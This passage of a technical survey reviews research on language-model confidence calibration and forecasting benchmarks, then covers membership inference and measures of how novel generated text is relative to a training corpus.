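The last two columns cast doubt on much of this comparison. A model that answers "no" should give "yes" a probability below 50%. The two counts nearly match for Claude, but GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a probability below 50% only once. It probably stated its confidence in whichever answer it chose, in which case the scoring treated a "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". Nel's figures support this reading. When GPT-5.2's confidence was above 90%, its yes-or-no answers were wrong 27.7% of the time, but the calibration table lists its accuracy in that range as only 33.7%. The other three models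 seem to have made the same mistake on some questions.

Nel also reports an average confidence that avoids the problem by counting a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". On this measure, Claude's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.5 points and the other models' by 9 to 16 points. So all five models were still overconfident, and Claude was still the best calibrated on average. But the ECE of 0.395, the four negative skill scores and the conclusion about reasoning can't be taken at face value.

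### Larger and newer forecasting tests

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (September 2026), Li, Li and Cong ran a test ten times as large. They gave six models 3,000 settled questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, and no other information. About half the events were settled by the end of 2024 and the rest on or after 30 June 2025.

On the later events, a constant forecast of the base rate scored about 0.216. Four Claude models did better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192 (skill scores of roughly 0.11 to 0.15), and the differences were statistically significant. Of two older Qwen2.5 models, the larger was indistinguishable from the base rate and the smaller was worse. The stronger models therefore commonly beat the base rate, though Li and colleagues call the margin "practically marginal".

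The paper describes the later events as coming after the training cutoffs of all the models, but its list of cutoffs contradicts this for three of the four Claude models. About 480 of the 1,152 later events had been settled by January 2026, the listed cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Leaked outcomes don't seem to explain the result, however, because Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score and its cutoff was March 2025, before any of the later events were settled.

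Li and colleagues also split the Brier score into three parts, a method that Murphy introduced in 1973:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across groups of similar forecasts, so lower values mean better calibration. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies are from the base rate $\bar{y}$, and higher values are better. Uncertainty is $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, which depends only on the questions.

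| Claude Opus | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier events | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Later events | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

On later events, the forecasts separated likely from unlikely outcomes less well, but their calibration error was about half as large. The confidence intervals for the two calibration errors overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance. Even so, calibration showed no sign of getting worse on events too recent for the model to have read much about them.

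The Claude models also made more similar errors on later events, with the correlation between their squared errors rising from 0.53 to 0.75. Li and colleagues attribute this to the models hedging in the same way when they can't recall an outcome. Agreement among such models is therefore weak evidence that a forecast is right.

Search improves forecasts because it supplies information from after the training cutoff. *Hindcast* (2026) gave models access to a fixed archive of Reddit posts written before the forecast date, which lowered the Brier score for eight of nine models, by up to 23%. The archive improved forecasts about sports, awards and trading but worsened those about entertainment, because it contained a lot of speculative hype that looked like evidence.

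Systems that combine search with several models now forecast about as well as the best people. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, gave the best model, GPT-4.5, a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, though, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

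Tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoid that problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same months. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question. In spring 2026, the bot team trailed by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, which, like the spring gap, is not statistically significant.

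These tournaments measure overall accuracy, which depends on both calibration and resolution. A good score limits how poorly calibrated a system can be, but it doesn't measure calibration separately. The results also apply to whole systems, which may search the news and average many forecasts. A single model answering from memory could be much less reliable.

### The hard-easy effect

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (May 2026). On average, the models were 88% confident but right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from law-school admission tests, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easier.

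Psychologists have documented the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. In both people and models, accuracy falls more than confidence as questions get harder. But logic problems and science trivia differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so comparing them isn't enough to attribute the pattern to difficulty.

The researchers therefore built LifeEval, in which difficulty varies and the subject doesn't. Each of its 808 questions gives a person's sex and a minimum age that the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the actual probability from US life tables. For a guess $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

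$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person lives to age $i$, given the sex and minimum age, and $q_i$ is the chance of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. Because the test compares a stated probability with a calculated one, luck in individual outcomes plays no part in the score.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their guesses had only a 9.6% chance of falling within that margin. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident at the hardest level, one year, and underconfident at the easiest, 20 years. Between the two, their confidence rose by 46 points, while the actual probability rose by 82.

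The effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured it as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the chance that the best possible guess succeeds. A slope of 0 means that confidence fell as much as difficulty rose, and a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly fell. The average slope was 0.17 for five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.73 for six chat models. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a slope of 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1 had a slope of 0.053. The reasoning models also had a much lower average ECE, 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

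Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation. If confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, it will adjust only partly to changes in difficulty, even without vanity or any other motive. LifeEval can't show whether this explains overconfidence on other subjects. Models can calculate the right confidence from life tables, which they may have seen in training, so the reasoning models' advantage may come partly from better calculation.

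### ConfidenceBench and recent frontier models

ConfidenceBench, released in July 2026, tests stated confidence on 200 private multiple-choice questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, ran 15 models on the questions three times. The four categories, with 50 questions each, are spatial reasoning, precise calculation, finding particular words in well-known texts, and facts the researchers considered unknowable. One "unknowable" question is about the colour of a kiosk on a street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

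The word questions show the limits of private tests. One is about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The question is new, but the novel's text may well be in the training corpus, so the difficulty may be in finding a word in text the model has already seen.

A volunteer with internet access also answered all the questions, with one minute for each. The last two columns below compare each Brier score with the score the model or person would have received by giving the same confidence on every question, equal to their own overall accuracy.

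| Model or person | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant confidence | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
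| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini answered more questions correctly, while Claude's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. The volunteer's confidence did this better than either model's.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. This is less damning than it seems. A random guesser is easy to calibrate, because it is wrong three times out of four and can say so. Claude Opus 4.1 had a slightly worse Brier score than the guesser, but it answered two-thirds of the questions correctly and its confidence carried some information. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than a constant confidence would have, so its confidence was actively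 misleading.

On the "unknowable" questions, strong models usually stated 25% confidence, the accuracy expected from random guessing, but they were right considerably more often. Their confidence reflected that they lacked the facts, but it was too low because some answers could evidently be inferred from the options.

Seven of the 15 models, all from the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, declined to answer some questions, often for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, at 18.7%. Most refusals across all models were on the word questions, often because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. Claude and the Gemini 3 models almost never refused and instead expressed doubt by reporting lower confidence. A refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a model abstains when it should.

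GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort. It scored 0.121 with high effort, but the difference between standard and high effort is within the variation between runs. The models in this test are no longer the strongest available. The wide gap between two Gemini 3.1 models shows that a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

### Separating difficulty from distance

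Questions about obscure subjects tend to be hard as well as far from the training data. On SimpleQA, for example, the models in the CALIBER experiments answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. Their large calibration errors could come from unfamiliar subjects or from the hard-easy effect, which would produce overconfidence on any questions with such low accuracy. LifeEval keeps its subject the same and shows that difficulty alone can have a large effect on calibration.

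A study could separate the effect of difficulty from that of distance from the training data by using a model whose training corpus is public. Researchers would count how often each subject appears in the corpus and sample many answers to estimate the model's accuracy on each question. They could then compare familiar and unfamiliar questions of equal accuracy. Suppose the model is right half the time on both groups. If its confidence is 75% on both, difficulty is enough to explain the overconfidence. If its confidence is 70% on familiar questions and 85% on unfamiliar ones, distance from the training data adds 15 points.

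Among unfamiliar questions with a measured accuracy of 50%, many will have a lower true accuracy that the samples overestimated by chance. Researchers would therefore need one set of samples to match the questions and another to measure accuracy.

An invented subject would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could put a mortality table for a fictional animal into the prompt and ask the same questions as in LifeEval. If the animal had the same survival odds as people, the subject would be less familiar but the questions would be equally difficult. A model that was equally well calibrated on both sets of questions would have stayed calibrated further from its training data.

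### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known early evidence that post-training (further training to follow instructions) can harm calibration is OpenAI's report on GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether the harm comes from post-training itself or from the chat format these models normally use, which labels each part of a conversation as the user's or the assistant's.

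They compared base and post-trained versions of six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional fields. A model's confidence in each option was the probability it assigned to that option's letter. The calibration scores cover all four options and are averaged over the six models.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
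| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Post-trained, without chat format | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Post-trained, with chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Post-training raised accuracy but tripled the expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format increased it slightly more. ECE rose much less in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model (from 0.057 to 0.109) than in the smallest Gemma 3 model (from 0.062 to 0.421). The study doesn't isolate which part of post-training is responsible. Possible causes include grading that rewards guessing and human raters' preference for confident answers.

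Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation and measured the model's confidence that it was correct. On average, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's part, by 0.16 when measured by P(True), 0.18 when stated as a percentage, and 0.27 when chosen from phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22.

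In the multiple-choice test, the researchers presented every option in turn as the model's answer, including options it would not have chosen. The effect therefore comes from labeling an answer as the model's own, even if the model didn't produce it. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for part of the difference. Still, the result fits Kim and Kang's finding that the preceding text can change a model's confidence in the same answer.

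Moving the answer to the user's part reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on the method. This improvement is easy to get, but it doesn't show that the models became better at recognizing errors. Three of the four options are always wrong, so almost any change that lowers confidence in all of them reduces ECE. A version without answer options gave smaller improvements of 0.06 to 0.18. In the multiple-choice test, confidence in the four options still totaled between 135% and 243% after the move, when it should have totaled 100%.

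### Leaks, small samples and other pitfalls

Outcomes can leak into a test even when every question closes after the training cutoff. An election may be decided in practice days before an exchange settles the bets, and developers often give a cutoff only to the nearest month. Two of the models in KalshiBench have a listed cutoff of October 2025, the month the benchmark's first questions closed. A model that can search may also find the outcome on an old page that someone edited after the event. A frozen archive like the one in *Hindcast* prevents this.

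When models are compared with people, one side may also have later information. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that a prediction market's closing price reflects news up to the moment it closes, while a model without search has no news from after its cutoff. The paper instead uses the market price on the cutoff date. But if nobody had bet by then, that price is just the starting value set by the market's creator, 50% by default, which makes it a weak human benchmark.

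Small samples make close comparisons unreliable. With about 1,500 questions, the 95% intervals in Li and colleagues' test extended about 0.010 on either side of a Brier score. With 300 questions, they would extend about 0.022, which is more than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.014 lead over the base rate in KalshiBench. Chance could easily have produced the headline result that one model beat the base rate. Even fewer answers fall within a narrow range of stated confidence. Claude gave "yes" a probability above 90% on only 20 questions, and 14 of them resolved "yes". A standard 95% interval for the true share of "yes" outcomes runs from about 48% to 86%.

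Prompt wording can change forecasts as well as confidence in factual answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether 15 models' forecasts of stock returns were consistent with one another. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 40.0% and 38.3% to two ranges that don't overlap, but 81.7% to the combined range instead of 78.3%. Someone betting against these forecasts could make a profit whatever happened, and Andrews and Sarkar measured inconsistency by the largest profit that could be guaranteed this way. Inconsistency varied about a hundredfold between models, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make the forecasts ten times as inconsistent. Measuring inconsistency doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so researchers can do it for questions that won't be settled for years.

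*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) identified phrases that predicted higher confidence in seven open models, including some that sound hesitant, such as "perhaps" and "wait". Telling the models to avoid these phrases lowered ECE in six of the seven, but telling them to use the phrases also lowered it in five. This makes the effect of wording hard to interpret, since the extra instructions may have mattered more than the phrases themselves.

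ECE also depends on how researchers group the answers. Suppose a model is 82% confident on 50 questions and right on 72% of them, and 88% confident on another 50 and right on 98%. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall between 80% and 90%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, and the ECE is 0.10.

Finer bins can inflate expected calibration error (ECE), because chance creates gaps between confidence and accuracy in small groups. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 300 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins would have an average ECE of about 0.06, half of what Claude Opus 4.5 scored on KalshiBench. Smoothed versions of ECE avoid fixed bins but can change how models compare. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar binned errors of 0.069 and 0.086, but their smoothed errors were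 0.059 and 0.115.

Averages across all questions can hide errors even in a well-designed test. On LifeEval, OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54.1%, and its guesses had an average chance of 54.2% of being close enough. But its slope of 0.189 implies that it was about 9 points overconfident on questions where the best possible guess had a 10% chance, and about 6 points underconfident on questions where the best possible guess had a 90% chance.

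## Detecting whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data, which a signal of corpus novelty would also have to do. Researchers use membership inference mainly to investigate privacy, copyright and leaked test questions, but it is also the most direct test of whether a model carries information about what its corpus contained.

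### Why a low loss is not enough

The simplest method uses the loss $\ell_\theta(x)$, the average surprisal of the tokens in a text $x$ under a model with parameters $\theta$, computed here with natural logarithms. Training lowers a model's loss on its training texts, so the test labels a text as seen if its loss is below some threshold. The test's weakness is that a good model also predicts much unseen text accurately, as Wu and Cao (2025) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*.

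Suppose a rare sentence about the drains of a small village was in a model's training data. Its loss is 3.0 per token, compared with 3.6 in similar models that weren't trained on it. A common sentence from a weather report was not in the data, and its loss is 2.0 in all the models. A test based on loss alone ranks the weather sentence as more likely to have been in the training data, so no threshold can label both sentences correctly. Subtracting the loss in the other models separates them correctly, because the difference is −0.6 for the rare sentence and 0 for the common one. If the rare sentence has 20 tokens, it is $e^{12}$, or about 160,000, times as probable in this model as in the others.

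Raw loss mostly reflects how predictable a text is, which also makes raw likelihood a poor anomaly score. Several methods try to correct for this without using other models. One divides the loss by the text's compressed size, since repetitive text is easy both to compress and to predict. Another, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable tokens, on the theory that unseen text is more likely to contain a few very improbable words.

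### Near-chance results and misleading test sets

Membership inference methods did badly in the first large evaluation on pretraining data. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public corpus called the Pile. AUROC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code, where it reached about 0.72.

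Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons why it is hard to detect whether a text was in the training data. First, developers train models on enormous corpora and usually go through each text only about once, so a single text has little effect on the model. Second, unseen text often overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data, and the figure for code was 76.9%.

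Other studies had reported AUROCs of around 0.8, but many had separated seen from unseen texts by date. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its seen texts from Wikipedia articles written before 2017 and its unseen texts from articles written after the start of 2023, so a method can succeed by recognizing recent subjects. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Das, Zhang and Tramèr trained a classifier on word counts alone. Without access to a language model, the classifier identified 94.7% of the "seen" articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones, far better than the best published method on that test.

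Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by using the order of training. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data, so texts used before a given training step come from the same distribution as those used after it. Wang's team took the models at step 97,000 and tried to distinguish texts already used in training from texts used later. Across six methods and five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUROCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, which is indistinguishable from chance.

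### The likelihood-ratio attack

Those results could mean that the methods were weak or that the models contained little information to find. The likelihood-ratio attack is a stronger method that extends the comparison in the two-sentence example. The researcher trains many reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of texts, so that about half the models have seen any given text. For a text $x$, the researcher fits one normal distribution to its losses in the models that saw it and another to its losses in the models that did not. The score is the ratio of the two densities at the loss in the model under examination:

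$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell_\theta(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell_\theta(x))}$$

Suppose the rare sentence's loss averages 3.0 in models that saw it and 3.6 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The observed loss of 3.0 gives a likelihood ratio of $e^{4.5} \approx 90$, which is strong evidence that the sentence was in the training data. Suppose the common sentence's loss averages 1.9 in models that saw it and 2.0 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. Its observed loss of 2.0 gives a ratio of $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, which is slight evidence that it was not in the training data.

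The attack takes a lot of compute because it requires training many models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They used 128 of these models for each attack, and doubling that number improved the result by only 0.2%.

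The attack clearly beat chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 whenever the researchers trained the models in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of data suited to their size. The AUROC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Ten passes over the same data raised it from 0.573 to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters.

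The attack's results for single texts were unstable. For many texts in the training data, its chance of detecting them was about 50%, and retraining the model with the data in a different order could reverse the result. Of the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked as most likely to have been in the training data, 713 were. The model was very unlikely to reproduce any of these 713 when given the beginning, so a text can be detectable even if the model would almost never write it. Even the easiest to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

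### One training run and its twin

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a single document makes in a larger training run. They repeated the final 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. From each of 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, they chose one by coin flip to replace part of the original training data and left the other out. They compared the resulting model with the developer's own, which was trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

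The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that the researchers had checked were new to the model. For each document, they computed the model's loss and subtracted the loss of one of several other models.

| Model used for comparison | AUROC | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | – |
| The same model before the last stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the original data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
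| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

The last column gives the number of matched pairs that a statistical test needs for an 80% chance of detecting that a collection was in the training data.

One exposure lowered the loss on a document by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.6 in the two-sentence example. The effect was consistent, with the inserted document's loss falling more than its twin's in 85.4% of pairs, but it was too small to identify many individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents that had not been inserted, the comparison with the twin caught only 3.8% of those that had. If 0.2% of the documents tested had been in the training data, more than 99% of those flagged would be false alarms.

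The trace also depended on how often and when the model saw a document. For scientific papers from the online archive arXiv, the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, and the comparison began to detect most of the papers at four to eight copies. Documents inserted near the start of the stage retained at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. Further training to follow instructions caused a smaller loss, leaving 89% of the average effect.

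Even a comparison with the twin can mistake a new document for training data. ArXiv papers that were in neither model's training data were more likely under the retrained model, by 0.042 per token, probably because most of the inserted text came from other arXiv papers. That is more than the 0.023 that an arXiv paper gained from being in the training data itself. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A new paper in a well-covered field can therefore look like training data because the model was trained on similar papers.

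### Signals that need no outside model

Some methods use only the model being tested. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces one, the n-gram coverage attack, that doesn't even need token probabilities. The researcher gives the model the first half of a text, samples 50 or 100 continuations, and compares each with the real second half. Coverage is the share of the real second half made up of word sequences, of at least a chosen length, that also appear in the continuation. Suppose the second half has 100 words and a continuation reproduces one run of 12 words and another of 5. With a minimum length of 4, the coverage is 17%, and with a minimum of 6, it is 12%. The text's score is the highest coverage among all the continuations.

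On excerpts from books, this method and its close variants separated famous works from books published after the training cutoff of three GPT-3.5 models, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.93. The comparison favours the method because famous books are widely quoted, so a corpus may contain many copies of the same passage, and because the two groups differ in date. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the date problem and built a harder test from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. On that test, coverage reached only 0.55 to 0.64. For one version of GPT-4o, it fell from 0.83 on an ordinary date-based test to 0.55 on the harder one. On the Pile and another public corpus, where the researchers had better records of what the models had seen, coverage scored 0.52 to 0.54.

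High coverage is good evidence that a text was in the training data, because a model is unlikely to produce a long and distinctive passage word for word by chance. Low coverage is weak evidence that it wasn't, since models can't recite most of the texts they were trained on. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes a method that samples one word at a time from the real text and gives credit for words of similar meaning, to avoid penalizing a continuation that departs early from the original.

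A model's activations may carry information about its training exposure that doesn't appear in its output. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, 2026) tested this with invented biographies, so there was a record of which ones the model had been shown. Suslov fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on about 156,000 questions and answers about the invented people. After five passes through the data, the model correctly answered all 384 sampled training questions. A small classifier then used the activations at the end of a question to predict whether it concerned biographies the model had been shown, ones it had not, or a mixture.

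The classifier was right 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing "shown", but only 44% to 53% of the time on mixed questions. Its accuracy was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, which include the fact to be checked, but about 46% on questions that required the model to recall a fact, where a constant guess would score 39%. Giving the classifier access to the model's weights barely changed its accuracy, though the added component compressed the weights so heavily that it may have lost the relevant information.

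These results are evidence that the model has an internal signal of what it saw in training. The conditions were favourable, because the model saw each biography many times, in several kinds of question, and the classifier was trained on labelled examples. The experiment also had no baseline that predicted exposure from the wording of the questions alone, so part of the classifier's accuracy may come from the wording.

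### Novelty as a relation

Corpus novelty is a relation between an output and a corpus, so the same sentence can be new relative to one corpus and old relative to another. Suppose two developers train models on corpora that differ only in whether they contain a common sentence about the weather, and the two models are practically identical. Any score calculated from only the model and the sentence would be the same in both cases, so it would be wrong about the sentence's novelty in one of them.

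The experiments with reference models fit this argument well. Banaei and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.519 to 0.767 by adding a second model, keeping the documents and the model being tested the same. The second model provided an estimate of what the loss would have been without training on the document, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

Despite this argument, a model may still carry some information about novelty. Two corpora usually produce slightly different weights, and the difference may be readable. The inserted documents did leave a trace, and a model can supply part of the missing comparison itself. One score Banaei and colleagues tested compares each token's log-probability with its expected value under the model's own predictions at that point. It needs no second model, and it reached an AUROC of 0.566 overall and 0.636 on recent arXiv papers. Suslov's classifier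 and the features for unknown names found by Ferrando and colleagues also give partial signals. Banaei and colleagues did not test methods that use activations, so a better internal signal may exist.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a model's weights contain some information about what it was trained on. That information can be easy to detect if a text appeared repeatedly in training. If the text appeared only once, the effect of training on it is hard to separate from the text's ordinary predictability without a closely matched model for comparison. Suslov's classifier also needed outside information, because its training labels came from a record of the corpus.

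Applying these tests to a model's own writing creates another difficulty. Let $p$ be the model's probability distribution over texts and $q$ that of a reference model. For texts sampled from the model, the average logarithm of the ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \ge 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero only when they are the same. A model's own output will therefore tend to look like training data in a comparison based on this divergence, even if none of it appears in the corpus. The threshold for detecting training data would have to be set using other outputs of the same model that are known to be absent from the corpus. Confirming their absence requires searching the corpus, and the same search could also show whether the text in question was there.

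### Exact wording and borrowed ideas

Membership inference works best on exact wording because training raises the probability of particular tokens in a particular order. Each token of a copied passage can add a little evidence, and small changes to the wording can remove much of that evidence. When Duan and colleagues altered a tiny fraction of the tokens in texts from the training data, existing methods classified the altered texts as unseen, often more confidently than they did texts that really were unseen.

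A change of format can reduce the measured effect of inserting a text, even when the content is the same. Banaei and colleagues inserted papers as LaTeX, the typesetting code scientists write them in, and then measured the effect on text extracted from the PDFs. The effect was about 35% as large as on the LaTeX text, with a 95% interval from 10% to 53%.

In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrased texts, then tested whether the originals would be detected as training data. Detection was much less successful than after training on the originals, though the models had still learned the content. The originals remained somewhat detectable, especially when fine-tuning updated all the models' weights. The result concerns fine-tuning, which usually leaves a stronger trace than pretraining.

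A borrowed idea is harder to detect than a paraphrase. Suppose a model is trained on a paper that solves a counting problem by colouring the points of a grid, and later proposes the same trick for a scheduling problem. The proposal may share almost no phrases with the paper, so its probability is weak evidence of whether the paper was in the training data. Comparison with a reference model trained without the paper wouldn't show whether the idea was borrowed either, because the reference model could have learned the trick from a textbook. The right comparison would be a model trained on a corpus with every statement of the idea removed, in any notation, but finding all those statements would already reveal whether the idea was in the corpus.

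## Comparing generated text with the training corpus

When a developer publishes a model's training corpus, researchers can search it for a text instead of using membership inference, which tries to infer from the model whether the text was there. The result of the search still depends on what they count as a match.

### Counting word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. Suppose the corpus consists of two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "a dog slept on the sofa", and a model writes "the dog sat on the sofa". Two of the model's five two-word sequences, "the dog" and "dog sat", do not occur in the corpus, so the sentence's 2-gram novelty is 40%.

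| Length | Sequences in the sentence | New sequences | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 words | 5 | "the dog", "dog sat" | 40% |
| 3 words | 4 | "the dog sat", "dog sat on" | 50% |
| 4 words | 3 | all three | 100% |

The sentence is a recombination, since every word in it appears in the corpus, but its measured novelty can be anything from 0% to 100% depending on the length of the word sequences being compared. A related measure doesn't require choosing a length. For each word, it uses the length of the longest sequence ending at that word that occurs in the corpus. In the example, these lengths are 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 words, an average of about 1.8.

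People also repeat common phrases, so these numbers mean little without human text for comparison. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues introduced a set of tests called RAVEN in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023) and applied them to four models, including GPT-2. They gave each model the start of a human text and compared its continuation with the real one. The models chose each word from the 40 most probable. In text from three models trained on Wikipedia articles, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, meaning they did not appear in the training data, compared with 6% in the human text. Sequences longer than six words were new more often in the models' text than in the human text. But GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words from its training data. The 100-word sequences that models copied appeared more than ten times in the training data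 on average, while a typical 100-word sequence appears once.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, built an index of the Pile that can find matches of any length among its 334 billion tokens. They compared text from the Pythia models with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected. In the largest model's text, 8% of two-token sequences were new, compared with 5% in the human text, but for ten-token sequences the figures were 93% and 98%. Many of the long copies were software licences and standard lines of code.

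The two studies seem to disagree about both short and long sequences, and two choices of method probably explain much of the conflict. Merrill and colleagues let the model sample from all possible tokens, which produces more unusual wording than sampling from the 40 most likely. They also avoided human text from the same collection as the training data, because such collections contain many duplicates. In the Pile, a quarter of the held-out documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training documents. When both teams sampled from all tokens and compared the output with held-out text from the same collection as the training data, both found that the models' sequences were new more often than the human ones.

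N-gram novelty also depends on the model's size and how it chooses tokens. The average longest match grew from 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 in the largest, compared with 4.7 in human text. When the largest model always chose the most probable token, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93% to 69%.

### Searching for similar meaning

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "the old bridge collapsed after the flood", and a model writes "when the waters rose, the ancient crossing gave way". The two sentences have no two consecutive words in common, so n-gram matching finds no borrowing. Their embeddings should still be close together, because embeddings represent meaning.

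Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, define the semantic novelty of an output $y$ as its distance from the nearest text $d$ in the corpus $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

Here $\phi$ computes the embedding, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the embeddings of the two bridge sentences had a cosine of 0.9, the novelty of the second sentence could be at most 0.1, however different the wording.

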